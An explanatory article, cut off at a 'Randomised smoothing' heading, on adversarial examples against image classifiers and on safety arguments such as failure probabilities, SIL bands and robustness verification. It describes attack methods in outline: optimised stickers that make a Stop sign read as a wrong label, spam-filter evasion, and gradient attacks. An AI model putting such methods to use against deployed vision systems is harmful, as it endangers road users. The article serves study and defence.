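# Security and Safety of Deep Neural Networks: Adversarial Examples and Probabilistic Safety Arguments

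## What do safety and security mean for a neural network?

A deep neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that somebody wrote. Engineers build such networks into cars, robots and medical devices, usually as one part among many, called a *learned component*. In a car, for example, the network finds the pedestrians in a camera image, and conventional software decides when to brake. In 2013 researchers showed that very small, deliberate changes to an image can make a deep network give a badly wrong answer, and a large literature on attacks and defences followed. Safety engineers must show that a machine containing a learned component is unlikely to hurt anyone, and their methods come from chemical plants, railways and aircraft. The two groups share many words but often use them to measure different things. The example of a car's camera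 and a Stop sign introduces the vocabulary of both.

### The sign and the stickers

A *classifier* is a network that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For a road-sign classifier, the input is a cropped photograph, stored as a list of numbers (three colour values per pixel, each from 0 to 255), and the labels are "Stop", "Speed Limit 45" and so on. We write $x$ for the image, $y$ for its true label and $f$ for the network. The network is right when $f(x) = y$, and its accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly.

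Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, built two road-sign classifiers, with 91% and 95.7% accuracy on their test sets, and then attacked them. Their method starts from photographs of a sign at many distances and angles, plus synthetic variations in brightness and position. A search then looks for one pattern of patches that pushes the classifier towards a chosen wrong label across all of those images at once. A mask confines the pattern to the surface of the sign and gives it the look of graffiti, and a penalty steers the search away from colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The team printed the result as black and white stickers and put them on a real Stop sign. The classifier under attack returned the chosen wrong label for every image taken in the laboratory and for 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving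 car. A human driver would have seen a vandalised Stop sign. (The car only carried the camera. No self-driving system took part.)

A photograph of the stickered sign is an *adversarial example*: an input that somebody has altered, usually slightly and on purpose, so that a network gives a wrong output. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, so it succeeds when $f(x') \neq y$, where $x'$ is the altered image and $y$ is the correct label. Eykholt and colleagues ran a targeted attack, which needs $f(x') = y^*$ for a particular wrong label $y^*$. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US standards institute NIST, classes both as evasion, in which the attacker works on the input of a finished network. Poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, is a separate subject.

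"Slightly" needs a definition before anyone can measure or prove anything about it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual one. Given a measure of distance $\mathcal{D}$ and a budget $\epsilon$, an altered image $x'$ is an adversarial example for the original $x$ if $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \leq \epsilon$ and the classifier gets $x'$ wrong. All the images within $\epsilon$ of the original form the *perturbation ball* around it. A common choice of distance, written $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change to any single number in the image. With $\epsilon = 8$, no colour value in the Stop-sign photograph may change by more than 8 steps out of 255, which a person would hardly notice. Even for a thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels, such a ball can hold $17^{3072}$ images, a number with about 3,780 digits and far too many to check one at a time.

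*Adversarial robustness* means that no image in the ball fools the classifier. It is a worst-case property, so one such image is enough to violate it.

The stickers fall outside that ball, because a white patch on red paint changes some colour values by far more than 8 steps. The stickers could therefore still fool a classifier that is perfectly robust inside it. Carlini and colleagues concede that robustness in such balls does not imply robustness against realistic attackers. They still defend testing within the small ball as an exercise, because a network that fails there will almost certainly fail against less restricted attacks, and because a precise definition lets other people refute a claimed defence.

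The seriousness of the sticker attack depends on what the attacker needed to carry it out. These assumptions are part of a *threat model*, which Carlini and colleagues divide into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Here the attacker's goal is to make the classifier output one specific wrong label. The attacker's capabilities are limited to altering the sign, without touching the car or the scenery behind the sign. Eykholt and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the classifier, known as *white-box* access, arguing that an attacker could reconstruct a close copy of a car's network anyway. Under *black-box* access, the attacker can only submit images and see the classifier's answers. This restriction offers limited protection, since Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

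A success rate therefore applies only to the threat model it was measured under. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing rates across threat models or attack objectives. The 84.8% rate is for one sign, one attack objective and a white-box attacker, with the stickers already in place.

### Hazards and the failure probability

A safety engineer looking at the same junction starts from the possible harm. A *hazard* is a condition of the system that can lead to an accident. Here the hazard is the car entering the junction without stopping, which a misread sign or worn brakes could cause. Some misreadings are more dangerous than others. If the classifier labels a Stop sign "Speed Limit 45", the car may drive into crossing traffic, while the opposite error usually causes only an unnecessary stop. *Reliability Assessment and Safety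 Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction for traffic lights, classing red labelled as green as a safety failure and green labelled as red as a performance failure.

A *safety case* is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Its purpose is to persuade a regulator, and UK law requires one for nuclear plants. The form that Dong and colleagues use starts with a top-level claim ("this car is acceptably safe on these roads") and splits it into smaller claims ("it misreads less than a given fraction of Stop signs") until each one is supported by something an engineer can produce, such as test records or a proof. The top-level claim specifies the roads because a case that holds for Arizona does not automatically hold for Norway.

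To put a number on the smaller claim one needs to know what the car will meet. The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the inputs that a system will meet in use. Write $\mathrm{Op}(x)$ for the probability that image $x$ is the next one, and let $I(x)$ be 1 if the system fails on $x$ and 0 if it does not. The *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd, is then

$$\text{pfd} = \sum_{x} \mathrm{Op}(x)\, I(x),$$

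the total probability of all the inputs on which the system fails. For a classifier Dong and colleagues count every misclassification as a failure, replace the sum by an integral where inputs vary continuously, and call the result the probability of misclassification per random input. Ordinary test accuracy is a close relative. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, define a classifier's true accuracy as its average over every image it could ever receive, and note that one can weight the average towards images that turn up more often or whose misreading costs more.

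The weights can matter more than the network does. Suppose that 90% of a car's encounters with Stop signs happen in clear daylight, where the classifier fails once in 10,000 times; that 9.9% happen in rain or dusk, where it fails once in 1,000; and that in the remaining 0.1% snow covers part of the sign and it fails once in 10. Grouping the sum by condition gives

$$0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.099 \times 0.001 + 0.001 \times 0.1 \approx 0.00029.$$

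Snowy signs make up one encounter in a thousand but contribute over a third of the total pfd. If the same car, running the same code, is used where snow accounts for 5% of encounters, rain and dusk for 10% and daylight for 85%, the pfd rises to about 0.0052, eighteen times its previous value.

### Safety integrity levels

Whether 0.00029 is good enough depends on the consequences of a failure. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, grades the required reliability into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains that a safety function prevents a hazard from starting, or detects that it has started and acts to end it or limit the consequences. For example, a valve performs a safety function if it shuts when the pressure in a pipeline gets too high. If the function has to act no more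 than about once a year, it counts as low demand, and engineers state its probability of failure per demand. If it has to act more often or continuously, they state its rate of dangerous failures per hour.

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a training guide from an industry group, lists the bands per demand and the factor by which a function in each band reduces risk. Goldman and Tsotsos list the hourly ceilings.

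| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

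In each band the higher figure is the ceiling. The risk reduction factors go with the column for demands.

The hourly column applies to the imaginary classifier because a car meets far more than one Stop sign a year. The per-demand column, which is easy to use by mistake, would put the classifier's failure rate of 0.00029 in the SIL 3 band and make it look excellent. At ten Stop signs an hour, the classifier fails 0.0029 times an hour, almost 300 times the ceiling for SIL 1. To get under that ceiling, it would have to misread fewer than one sign in a million.

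Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, made a similar calculation for a network that processes ten images a second. The network would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to fail only once in a thousand hours, which is still a hundred times too often for SIL 1. This calculation is pessimistic because it counts every wrong frame as a failure, while a real car can compare successive frames before it acts. Lohn also notes that the levels apply to whole functions, so a reliable function can contain less reliable parts, provided they do not all fail together.

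Applying these figures to a learned component at all is a more basic problem. The 61508 Association works through the example of a pressure-protection system with three pressure sensors, a logic unit and a pair of valves. Each part has a failure rate from a certificate or a data handbook, and standard formulas combine the rates into 0.00129 failures per demand, which is within SIL 2. (More pessimistic assumptions about shared causes of failure, and about how many faults the yearly test finds, raise it to 0.00339.) These probabilities describe random hardware failures, such as a valve that sticks. A trained network does not wear out. It normally returns the same label for the same image, whether right or wrong, so the randomness comes from which image it receives next. For conventional software, IEC 61508 prescribes development methods instead of counting failures, and Lohn cites the aviation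 software standard DO-178C for the position that the likelihood of a software error cannot be quantified the way random hardware faults can. SIL figures are a useful yardstick for a road-sign classifier, but using them for one requires a justification that hardware such as a valve does not.

### Unintended harm and intended attack

Snow or stickers on a road sign can cause the same wrong label and the same crash. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent. Under its definitions, an AI system is safe if it avoids causing "unintended harmful outcomes" despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. It is secure if it stays "resilient against intentional attacks" on its data, algorithms or operations. The snow is therefore a safety problem and the stickers are a security problem, although one can lead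 to the other. If an attacker hijacks a car and it crashes, the paper counts the hijacking as a security breach and the crash as a safety failure.

Sending a message over a noisy line illustrates the difference between safety and security. To catch accidental damage, Alice appends a *checksum*, a short number computed from the message by a public formula, and Bob recomputes it on arrival. With a 32-bit checksum, random garbling goes undetected only about once in four billion times. But a forger who rewrites the message can compute a new checksum with the same formula, and Bob's check will pass every time. The checksum isn't defective, but its one-in-four-billion error rate applies only to random noise. To detect forgery, Alice needs a *message authentication code*, a tag that depends on both the message and a secret key she shares with Bob. Without the key, the forger cannot produce a valid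 tag for the altered message.

Official documents also separate safety from security. The draft third edition of IEC 61508, a safety standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets requirements for malevolent action only in the analysis of hazards and risks, and refers to other standards for the rest. The 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects that edition in early 2027, and the 2010 edition applies until then. Vassilev and colleagues, who write about security, leave out failures that arise without an attacker, such as inaccuracy.

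"AI safety" is also used much more broadly. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use among the risks that safety covers, and some researchers classify adversarial robustness as part of AI safety. Here, the terms have the narrower meanings used by Lin and colleagues: safety concerns unintended harm, and security concerns deliberate attacks.

Intent matters to the mathematics because safety evidence averages over a distribution of inputs, while an attacker can choose the input. In the formula for the pfd, $\mathrm{Op}(x)$ is the weight given to each image. Hardly any Stop signs carry the exact sticker pattern that Eykholt and colleagues computed, so images of such signs have a weight close to zero and add almost nothing to the sum. But an attacker can print the stickers and put them on a sign. If $A$ is the set of images that the attacker can bring about, security depends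 on whether $I(x) = 1$ for any $x$ in $A$, however small $\mathrm{Op}(x)$ is.

Random testing can miss failures that an attacker would find. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure, so testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. They argue that safety engineers should therefore care about attacks, because if a strong adversary searches for a failure and finds none, one is unlikely to occur by chance. This inference applies only to the kinds of inputs the adversary searched, however, and a search confined to small changes in pixel values would not include a sign half covered in snow. A robust classifier can also be inaccurate. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every image, so that no perturbation can change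 its output but every image of something else is mislabeled.

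## Why did adversarial examples and safety assurance become separate fields?

Research on attacks against learned classifiers grew out of spam filtering, where designers expect an opponent, while safety assurance grew out of work on machinery that can hurt people by accident. Researchers in each field designed tests for their own problem, so when both groups began studying the deep networks in cars, they found it hard to use each other's results.

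### From spam filters to photographs

In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a filter while keeping the email readable. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, counts these emails as the first adversarial examples against such filters. The filters were linear, meaning that they gave each word a weight and added up the weights. Suppose a filter blocks every email that scores above 0, and an advertisement scores 3. The spammer can misspell the words with high weights, or add words typical of legitimate email. Adding four words with a weight of −1 each lowers the score to −1, so the filter lets the advertisement through.

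Filters improved, and from 2005 spammers put their text inside attached images. Defenders responded with software that reads text in images, and spammers then added noise to the images. Biggio and Roli call this an arms race and advise designers to simulate attacks before they release a system.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a conference paper of 2013 that went online four years later, extended such attacks from linear filters to neural networks and other non-linear classifiers. Let $g(x)$ be the classifier's score for a file $x$, positive for malicious and negative for legitimate. Starting from a malicious file $x^0$, the attacker looks for

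$$x^* = \arg\min_x\, g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \leq d_{\max},$$

the lowest-scoring file within a distance $d_{\max}$ of the original. The search works by gradient descent. It calculates how the score responds to each feature of the file, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, returns to the boundary if the step went too far, and repeats until the score stops falling. An attacker who cannot see the classifier can train a substitute on similar data and attack that. The team tried the method on detectors of malware in PDF files, where an attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove any, and found them easy to evade.

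The paper also explains that ordinary accuracy tests were inadequate because they assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as past ones, but a spammer changes the distribution in response to the filter. Safety engineers kept the assumption, with precautions, because conditions such as snow do not change in response to the classifier.

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues discovered that tiny changes to an image can fool a deep network. According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), much of the research that followed was motivated by this observation and not by security. In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed measuring a network's error rate inside a perturbation ball, the set of images within a fixed distance of an original image. If the ball is small enough, every image in it has the same true label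 as the original, so a program can check the network's answers without a person labelling the new images. Goodfellow and colleagues meant this as a toy problem and hoped that its solutions would carry over to harder ones.

Biggio and Roli complain that the newcomers rediscovered much of what spam and malware researchers already knew, and that many papers wrongly say the field began in 2014.

### A contest with fixed rules

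The toy problem became the standard test. Gilmer and colleagues worked out its rules from well over fifty papers on defences. The attacker receives a random image $x$ with label $y$ and may add any perturbation $\delta$ up to size $\epsilon$. The usual attack searches for the perturbation that most increases the network's loss $L$, a measure of how wrong its output is:

$$\delta_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} L(x + \delta,\, y).$$

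The defence's score is the share of images that the network then gets wrong,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathbb{1}\big(f(x + \delta_{\text{adv}}) \neq y\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the data. Like the pfd, this is an average over a distribution of images, but it counts an image as a failure if the attack finds a wrong answer anywhere in the ball around it.

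Finding the worst perturbation exactly is NP-hard in general, so researchers rely on approximate searches. A search that misses it makes a defence look better than it is. In three papers, Nicholas Carlini, David Wagner and Anish Athalye showed that 18 published defences were weaker than reported. If a defence does better against a white-box attacker than against a black-box one, the evaluation must have missed a stronger attack, because the white-box attacker could always use the black-box attacker's method.

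Gilmer and colleagues did not dispute that these errors exist. They objected that papers presented the contest as security research when hardly any real attacker would keep to its rules. They sorted attackers by what they can submit to the classifier:

- Some can make only changes that nobody could notice. The team found no convincing real case.
- Others can make any change that preserves the content. A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture, and the viewers won't mind.
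- A banned visitor who walks past a face-recognition camera and a guard can wear any disguise that does not arouse suspicion.
- Spammers and malware authors can submit anything that still advertises the product or does the damage.
- A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything at all up to its face-recognition camera.

The small-perturbation rules come closest to describing unnoticeable changes, but they still describe them poorly. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see but changes many pixel values a great deal, so the shifted photograph usually falls outside the ball of allowed changes around the original.

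Papers on defences often cited attacks on Stop signs as their motivation. Gilmer and colleagues point out that somebody who wants cars to crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light, and succeeds even against a perfect classifier. Wind also knocks signs down, so the car has to cope with a missing sign whether or not anyone attacks the sign.

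Their other main argument concerns ordinary errors. In what they call the *test set attack*, the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the classifier will get the next image wrong. Every defence they surveyed was open to this, and many had raised the error rate on unaltered images. If a defence raises that rate from 5% to 13%, an attacker who submits random photographs needs about eight tries on average instead of twenty. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that one should assume a system has become less secure if its test error has gone up.

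They also tested the strongest defence then available for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken this defence under its own rules. They altered only the background of each image, leaving the digit legible, and the defended network failed every time. Drawing a randomly placed line across the image also fooled the network, taking a median of six attempts and requiring no access to its internals.

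Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, dissented in a separate subsection. He argued that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The *fast gradient sign method*, an attack from the 2014 paper, moves every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the loss. The images it produces are such a tiny fraction of all possible images that random sampling would almost never find one, yet most undefended networks get them wrong. Losing some accuracy on ordinary inputs can therefore be worthwhile if attackers are common enough. In one comparison reproduced in the paper, a defended network was the better choice only if an attacker was present at least 7.1% of the time.

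Goodfellow seems right that test error alone is not enough to determine how secure a classifier is. But the 7.1% figure is useful only to someone who can estimate how often attackers will appear, and the paper gives no method for estimating that.

### The case for studying the worst case anyway

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues, Goodfellow again among them, accept much of this criticism. They even doubt the road-sign scenario, since few people stand to make money from crashing self-driving cars. But they give three reasons to study the worst case: to defend against real attackers, to find rare accidental failures that random testing would miss, and to compare how networks and people make decisions. On some tasks networks are more accurate than people, yet small perturbations can reduce their accuracy to chance, which suggests that they make decisions in a fundamentally different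 way.

The motive affects the choice of test. A spam filter whose attacker cannot see the model needs a different evaluation from a car's vision system. Carlini and colleagues still ask for a stated threat model, even for work with no security purpose, because without one no experiment could prove a defence wrong. Attackers must also stay within that threat model. If a defence is claimed to withstand only perturbations up to a certain size, a successful attack with a larger one does not refute the claim. The altered backgrounds therefore did not refute the MNIST defence, although they showed how narrow the claim was.

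Carlini and colleagues also insist on *adaptive* attacks, which the evaluator designs with full knowledge of the defence. Testing with older attacks shows little, since their inventors tuned them against other defences. Even a thorough evaluation shows only that the attacks tried so far failed, and someone may later find a better one.

### Safety cases for learned components

Safety engineers asked what a developer must show before using a neural network to control anything dangerous. Kurd and Kelly derived safety criteria for neural networks from a top-level goal in 2003, a year before the first spam papers. In 2017, Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann set out a safety argument for machine learning in automated driving. They used Goal Structuring Notation, which diagrams a safety case as claims and supporting evidence, and derived requirements from known weaknesses of learned models.

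Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, who worked on automated driving at the car-parts maker Bosch, review this history in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) and list nine concerns of their own. Adversarial examples appear under only one, the brittleness of networks, together with noise, bad weather and objects at odd angles. The other eight include training data that do not match real roads, a world that changes after training, rare situations, careless labelling, and test images that resemble the training images too closely. The team also criticises common accuracy metrics because they count failing to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away the same as failing to detect one directly in front of the car, even though the distant error is unlikely to matter at 30 km/h.

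Willers and colleagues judge attacks by how practical they are on the road. To change individual pixel values, an attacker would need access to the memory that holds the camera image, and they consider this threat probably negligible. They take stickers and patches more seriously because an attacker can put these in the street without hacking a vehicle. They argue that no threat model holds by default, so the developer must choose and justify one for each case. Carlini and colleagues had asked something similar of researchers a year earlier. A safety case also needs a threshold for sufficient robustness, but Willers and colleagues leave this open because there are no agreed thresholds.

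In *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* (2019), Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues outlined a safety case for an experimental autonomous vehicle and asked what evidence could support each claim. They considered proofs of *pointwise robustness*, which show that a classifier gives the same label throughout a neighbourhood of one input. They objected that the neighbourhoods in use were arbitrary and that nobody can list in advance all the inputs around which such a proof would have to hold. They also repeated points made by Gilmer and colleagues, including the example of the covered Stop sign, and concluded that these proofs could support only limited confidence.

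An analysis of YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program, found more familiar software faults in the code around the network. These included memory leaks and missing checks that could let the program load wrong but plausible weights into its network. An attack benchmark would not normally test for such faults.

Bloomfield and colleagues write that systems "are not safe if they are not secure" and want security work at every stage of development. But the available robustness results did not support the claims in their safety case.

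### Venues, measures and standards of proof

The two fields also published in different places and answered to different judges.

| | Adversarial examples | Safety assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Typical venues | The AISec workshop, machine-learning conferences such as ICLR, security conferences | The SAFECOMP conference on computer safety, dependability workshops, automotive engineering congresses |
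| Usual measure | Error rate under the best available attack in a perturbation ball | Probability or rate of dangerous failure in the intended use |
| Evidence | Failed attacks, or a proof for each test input | An argument that combines tests, proofs, development records and experience |
| What defeats a claim | One successful attack within the threat model | A gap in the argument, or a failure rate above the limit |
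| Who decides | Other researchers | A regulator or certification body |

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) argues that the two fields use different measures because they face different threats. Accident rates are fairly stable over time, so past data give reasonable estimates of their probability, apart from rare surprises, but attackers adapt, which makes past data a poor guide to their next attack. Safety research therefore tends to minimise average loss, while security research tends to minimise the largest loss an attacker can cause.

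A method can fail a security test and still do well on a safety test. Qi and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Dietterich, who found that a defence attackers had already bypassed still made a classifier considerably more robust to common image corruptions. A security reviewer would reject that defence, but a safety engineer worried about fog might want it. Conversely, some training methods that improve worst-case robustness lower accuracy on ordinary images.

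Funding was divided the same way. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning-enabled systems explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a separate programme on defences against deception. Other industries also separate safety from security. Nuclear negotiators, for example, have treated them as distinct subjects, although Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both. Qi and colleagues worry that one side's concerns can be overlooked when people use "safety" loosely. In Meta's 2023 report on its language model Llama 2, they counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", and none of the five referred to the security of AI.

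Recent surveys have not settled on a boundary between safety and security. Lin and colleagues (2025) separated the two by intent. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts their definitions, which make a malicious image patch a security problem, but it discusses robustness to attacks in its safety chapter because safety and robustness share many defences. It groups security with privacy. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) bases its account of AI security on the papers cited in 37 overviews of the field, and cautions that this literature may not fully capture safety.

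### The missing step

One early survey did cover both kinds of work. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018, revised 2020) reviews 202 papers on attack and defence, verification, testing and the interpretation of networks. It starts from certification, in which a manufacturer shows an authority that a product meets its requirements.

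According to the survey, attack and defence methods cannot certify a network directly because their results do not provide clear assurance evidence. An attack may find nothing simply because it is too weak. Verification gives a firmer answer, ideally either a proof that a property holds or an input that violates it. When the survey appeared, however, verification methods either worked only on small networks or gave only approximate bounds. Testing could handle large networks but could not prove that a property held.

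Among the open problems, Huang and colleagues ask how such low-level evidence could support a claim about a whole system, for instance that it will operate correctly for the next 100 days with a probability above 99%. If the system runs day and night and fails at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, this claim requires

$$e^{-2400\lambda} > 0.99, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda < 4.2 \times 10^{-6}.$$

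That is about one failure in 240,000 hours, within the hourly band for SIL 1. A proof that a classifier is robust around one photograph of a Stop sign does not give a failure rate per hour. To calculate one, an engineer would also need to know how often the car meets similar scenes, how the classifier behaves in all other scenes, and what the rest of the car does after a wrong label. Huang and colleagues could cite only one early attempt at this, a 2020 paper by Zhao and colleagues that used Bayesian inference.

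## What does an attack or a robustness proof show about the failure rate?

A successful attack shows that a network fails on some image close to a given one, while a robustness proof shows that no such image exists. Under a few conditions, a large set of proofs puts an upper limit on a classifier's failure probability, but a large set of attacks does not, even if all of them fail. For the best networks reported up to 2026, this upper limit from proofs is between a hundred and several thousand times higher than SIL 4 allows.

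### Three questions about one ball

A classifier computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest one. Its *margin* $m(x)$ is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the others, so the classifier is right when $m(x) > 0$. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and a perturbation ball $B$ around it, researchers ask three things:

- Does the ball contain an adversarial example? It does if the lowest margin in $B$ is zero or less.
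- How large is the largest safe ball? Its radius is the distance from $x$ to the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong.
- What is the greatest loss $L$ anywhere in $B$?

Carlini and colleagues give the usual measures of robustness for a dataset, which average the greatest loss or the smallest distance over all its images.

A classifier with only two inputs and two labels is small enough to answer all three by hand. Let its margin be

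$$m(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + 1,$$

where $\text{ReLU}(z)$, a function that many image networks apply between layers, equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The original "image" is the point $(2, 1)$, with margin $3 - 1 + 1 = 3$. If an attacker may change each input by up to 1, the ball is the square with $x_1$ between 1 and 3 and $x_2$ between 0 and 2. The lowest margin in that square is 1, along the edge where $x_2 = 0$, so it contains no adversarial example. The margin first reaches zero at $x_2 = -0.5$, so the largest safe ball has a radius of 1.5. The usual loss for two labels is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, which rises from 0.05 at the original point to at most 0.31 in the square. The label would change at 0.69.

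### What a gradient attack finds

The standard attack is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which repeats the small step of the fast gradient sign method many times. It starts at the original image or at a random point in the ball and, after each step, moves the input back into the ball if it has left.

In the example, the margin at $(2, 1)$ falls as $x_2$ falls, so PGD lowers $x_2$. Two steps of 0.5 reduce the margin from 3 to 2 and then to 1. PGD is then at the edge of the square and can't reduce the margin further. The attack fails because the square contains no adversarial example.

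Suppose the network has one more unit, which subtracts $12 \times \text{ReLU}(x_2 - 1.5)$ from the margin. This unit is switched off at $(2, 1)$, so PGD computes the same slope, takes the same path and again finds no failure. But at $(2, 2)$ the margin is now $4 - 0 + 1 - 6 = -1$, and the classifier is wrong. PGD missed this point because it decreased $x_2$ instead of increasing it. A random starting point would lead to the failure only if its $x_2$ were above 1.5, as it is in a quarter of the square, so ten random starts would still miss it about 6% of the time. In an image of 3,072 numbers, the corresponding region can be so small that no practical number of starts lands in it.

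Researchers guard against such misses by running several different attacks, usually with the AutoAttack package. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four attacks in AutoAttack: two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, a search for the nearest point at which the label changes, and a random search that needs no gradients. Using different attacks helps against *gradient masking*, in which a defence flattens or scrambles the slopes that PGD follows without removing any adversarial examples. However, adversarial examples may still exist even if all four attacks fail to find one.

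### Exact verification

An exact verifier settles the matter by cases. Each ReLU is either on or off, and once every unit's state is fixed, the margin is a linear function whose minimum is easy to calculate. In the original two-unit example, $x_1 + x_2$ is positive throughout the square, so only the second unit needs splitting:

- If $x_1 \geq x_2$, the margin is $2x_2 + 1$, which is at least 1.
- If $x_1 < x_2$, the margin is $x_1 + x_2 + 1$, which is more than 3.

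The lowest margin is therefore 1, which proves that the square is safe. For the network with the extra unit, the same procedure would also split at $x_2 = 1.5$ and return a counterexample.

Every undecided unit can double the number of cases, so fifty of them can produce about $10^{15}$. Practical verifiers use *branch and bound*. They compute a quick lower bound on the margin, discard every case in which that bound is positive, and split only the rest. The problem remains NP-hard, so researchers set a time limit. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) allowed 1,000 seconds per image in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. At that limit, verifying a selection of small networks trained with a single method took 1,311 hours. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and hardly changed the results.

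If the verifier runs out of time, the image counts as unproved, whether or not an adversarial example exists. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) give an extreme case in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They trained a network on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, and it withstood AutoAttack on 72.41% of test images. When they tried to verify the network on the first ten images, the verifier did not finish any of them within 1,000 seconds, and they record the network's certified accuracy as approximately zero.

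The other obstacle is the size of the networks. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) doubt that methods that are already hard to apply to a few thousand lines of ordinary code will scale to networks with millions or billions of neurons.

### Cheaper proofs from bounds

*Interval bound propagation* (IBP) avoids the case analysis. It computes a lower and an upper bound on every unit's value, one layer at a time. In the example, $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 1 and 5, and $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ lies between 0 and 3. The margin is therefore at least $1 - 3 + 1 = -1$. Since this bound is below zero, IBP cannot prove that the square is safe, even though it is. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest value of one unit, which requires $x_1 = 1$, with the highest value of the other, which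 requires $x_1 = 3$. For a square of half-width $\epsilon$, the bound is $3 - 4\epsilon$, so IBP can prove safety only up to a radius of 0.75, half the true safe radius.

A positive IBP bound is a valid proof, while a negative one leaves the question open. Attacks err in the other direction. For any image,

$$L_{\text{attack}} \leq \max_{x' \in B} L(f(x'), y) \leq L_{\text{bound}},$$

where $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the highest loss that an attack found and $L_{\text{bound}}$ is a loss calculated from a bound such as IBP's. Adversarial training reduces the left-hand side and tends to produce networks that nobody can verify. Training on the IBP bound alone produces networks that are easy to verify but less accurate. Melis and colleagues minimise a mixture of the two, with an adversarially trained "teacher" network supplying the target scores for the attacked images.

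Another way to get a bound is to limit how fast the margin can change. If it can change by at most $K$ for each unit of distance, no image closer than $m(x)/K$ can have a different label. $K$ is the network's *Lipschitz constant*, and multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound on it. Distance here usually means straight-line distance, written $\ell_2$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the example, the first layer turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_1 + x_2,\, x_1 - x_2)$, which stretches every distance by $\sqrt{2}$. ReLU never stretches a distance, and the final subtraction stretches it by at most $\sqrt{2}$. So $K$ is at most 2, and the safe radius is at least $3/2 = 1.5$, which is its exact value in this example.

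This product is usually far too high for a real network. It is exact here because the first layer stretches all directions equally, as a multiple of an orthogonal matrix does. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) built networks with up to two billion parameters out of orthogonal matrices to keep the bound tight. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that once such a network is trained, a certificate takes no more computation than classifying the image once. However, this approach restricts the choice of layers.

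### Randomised smoothing

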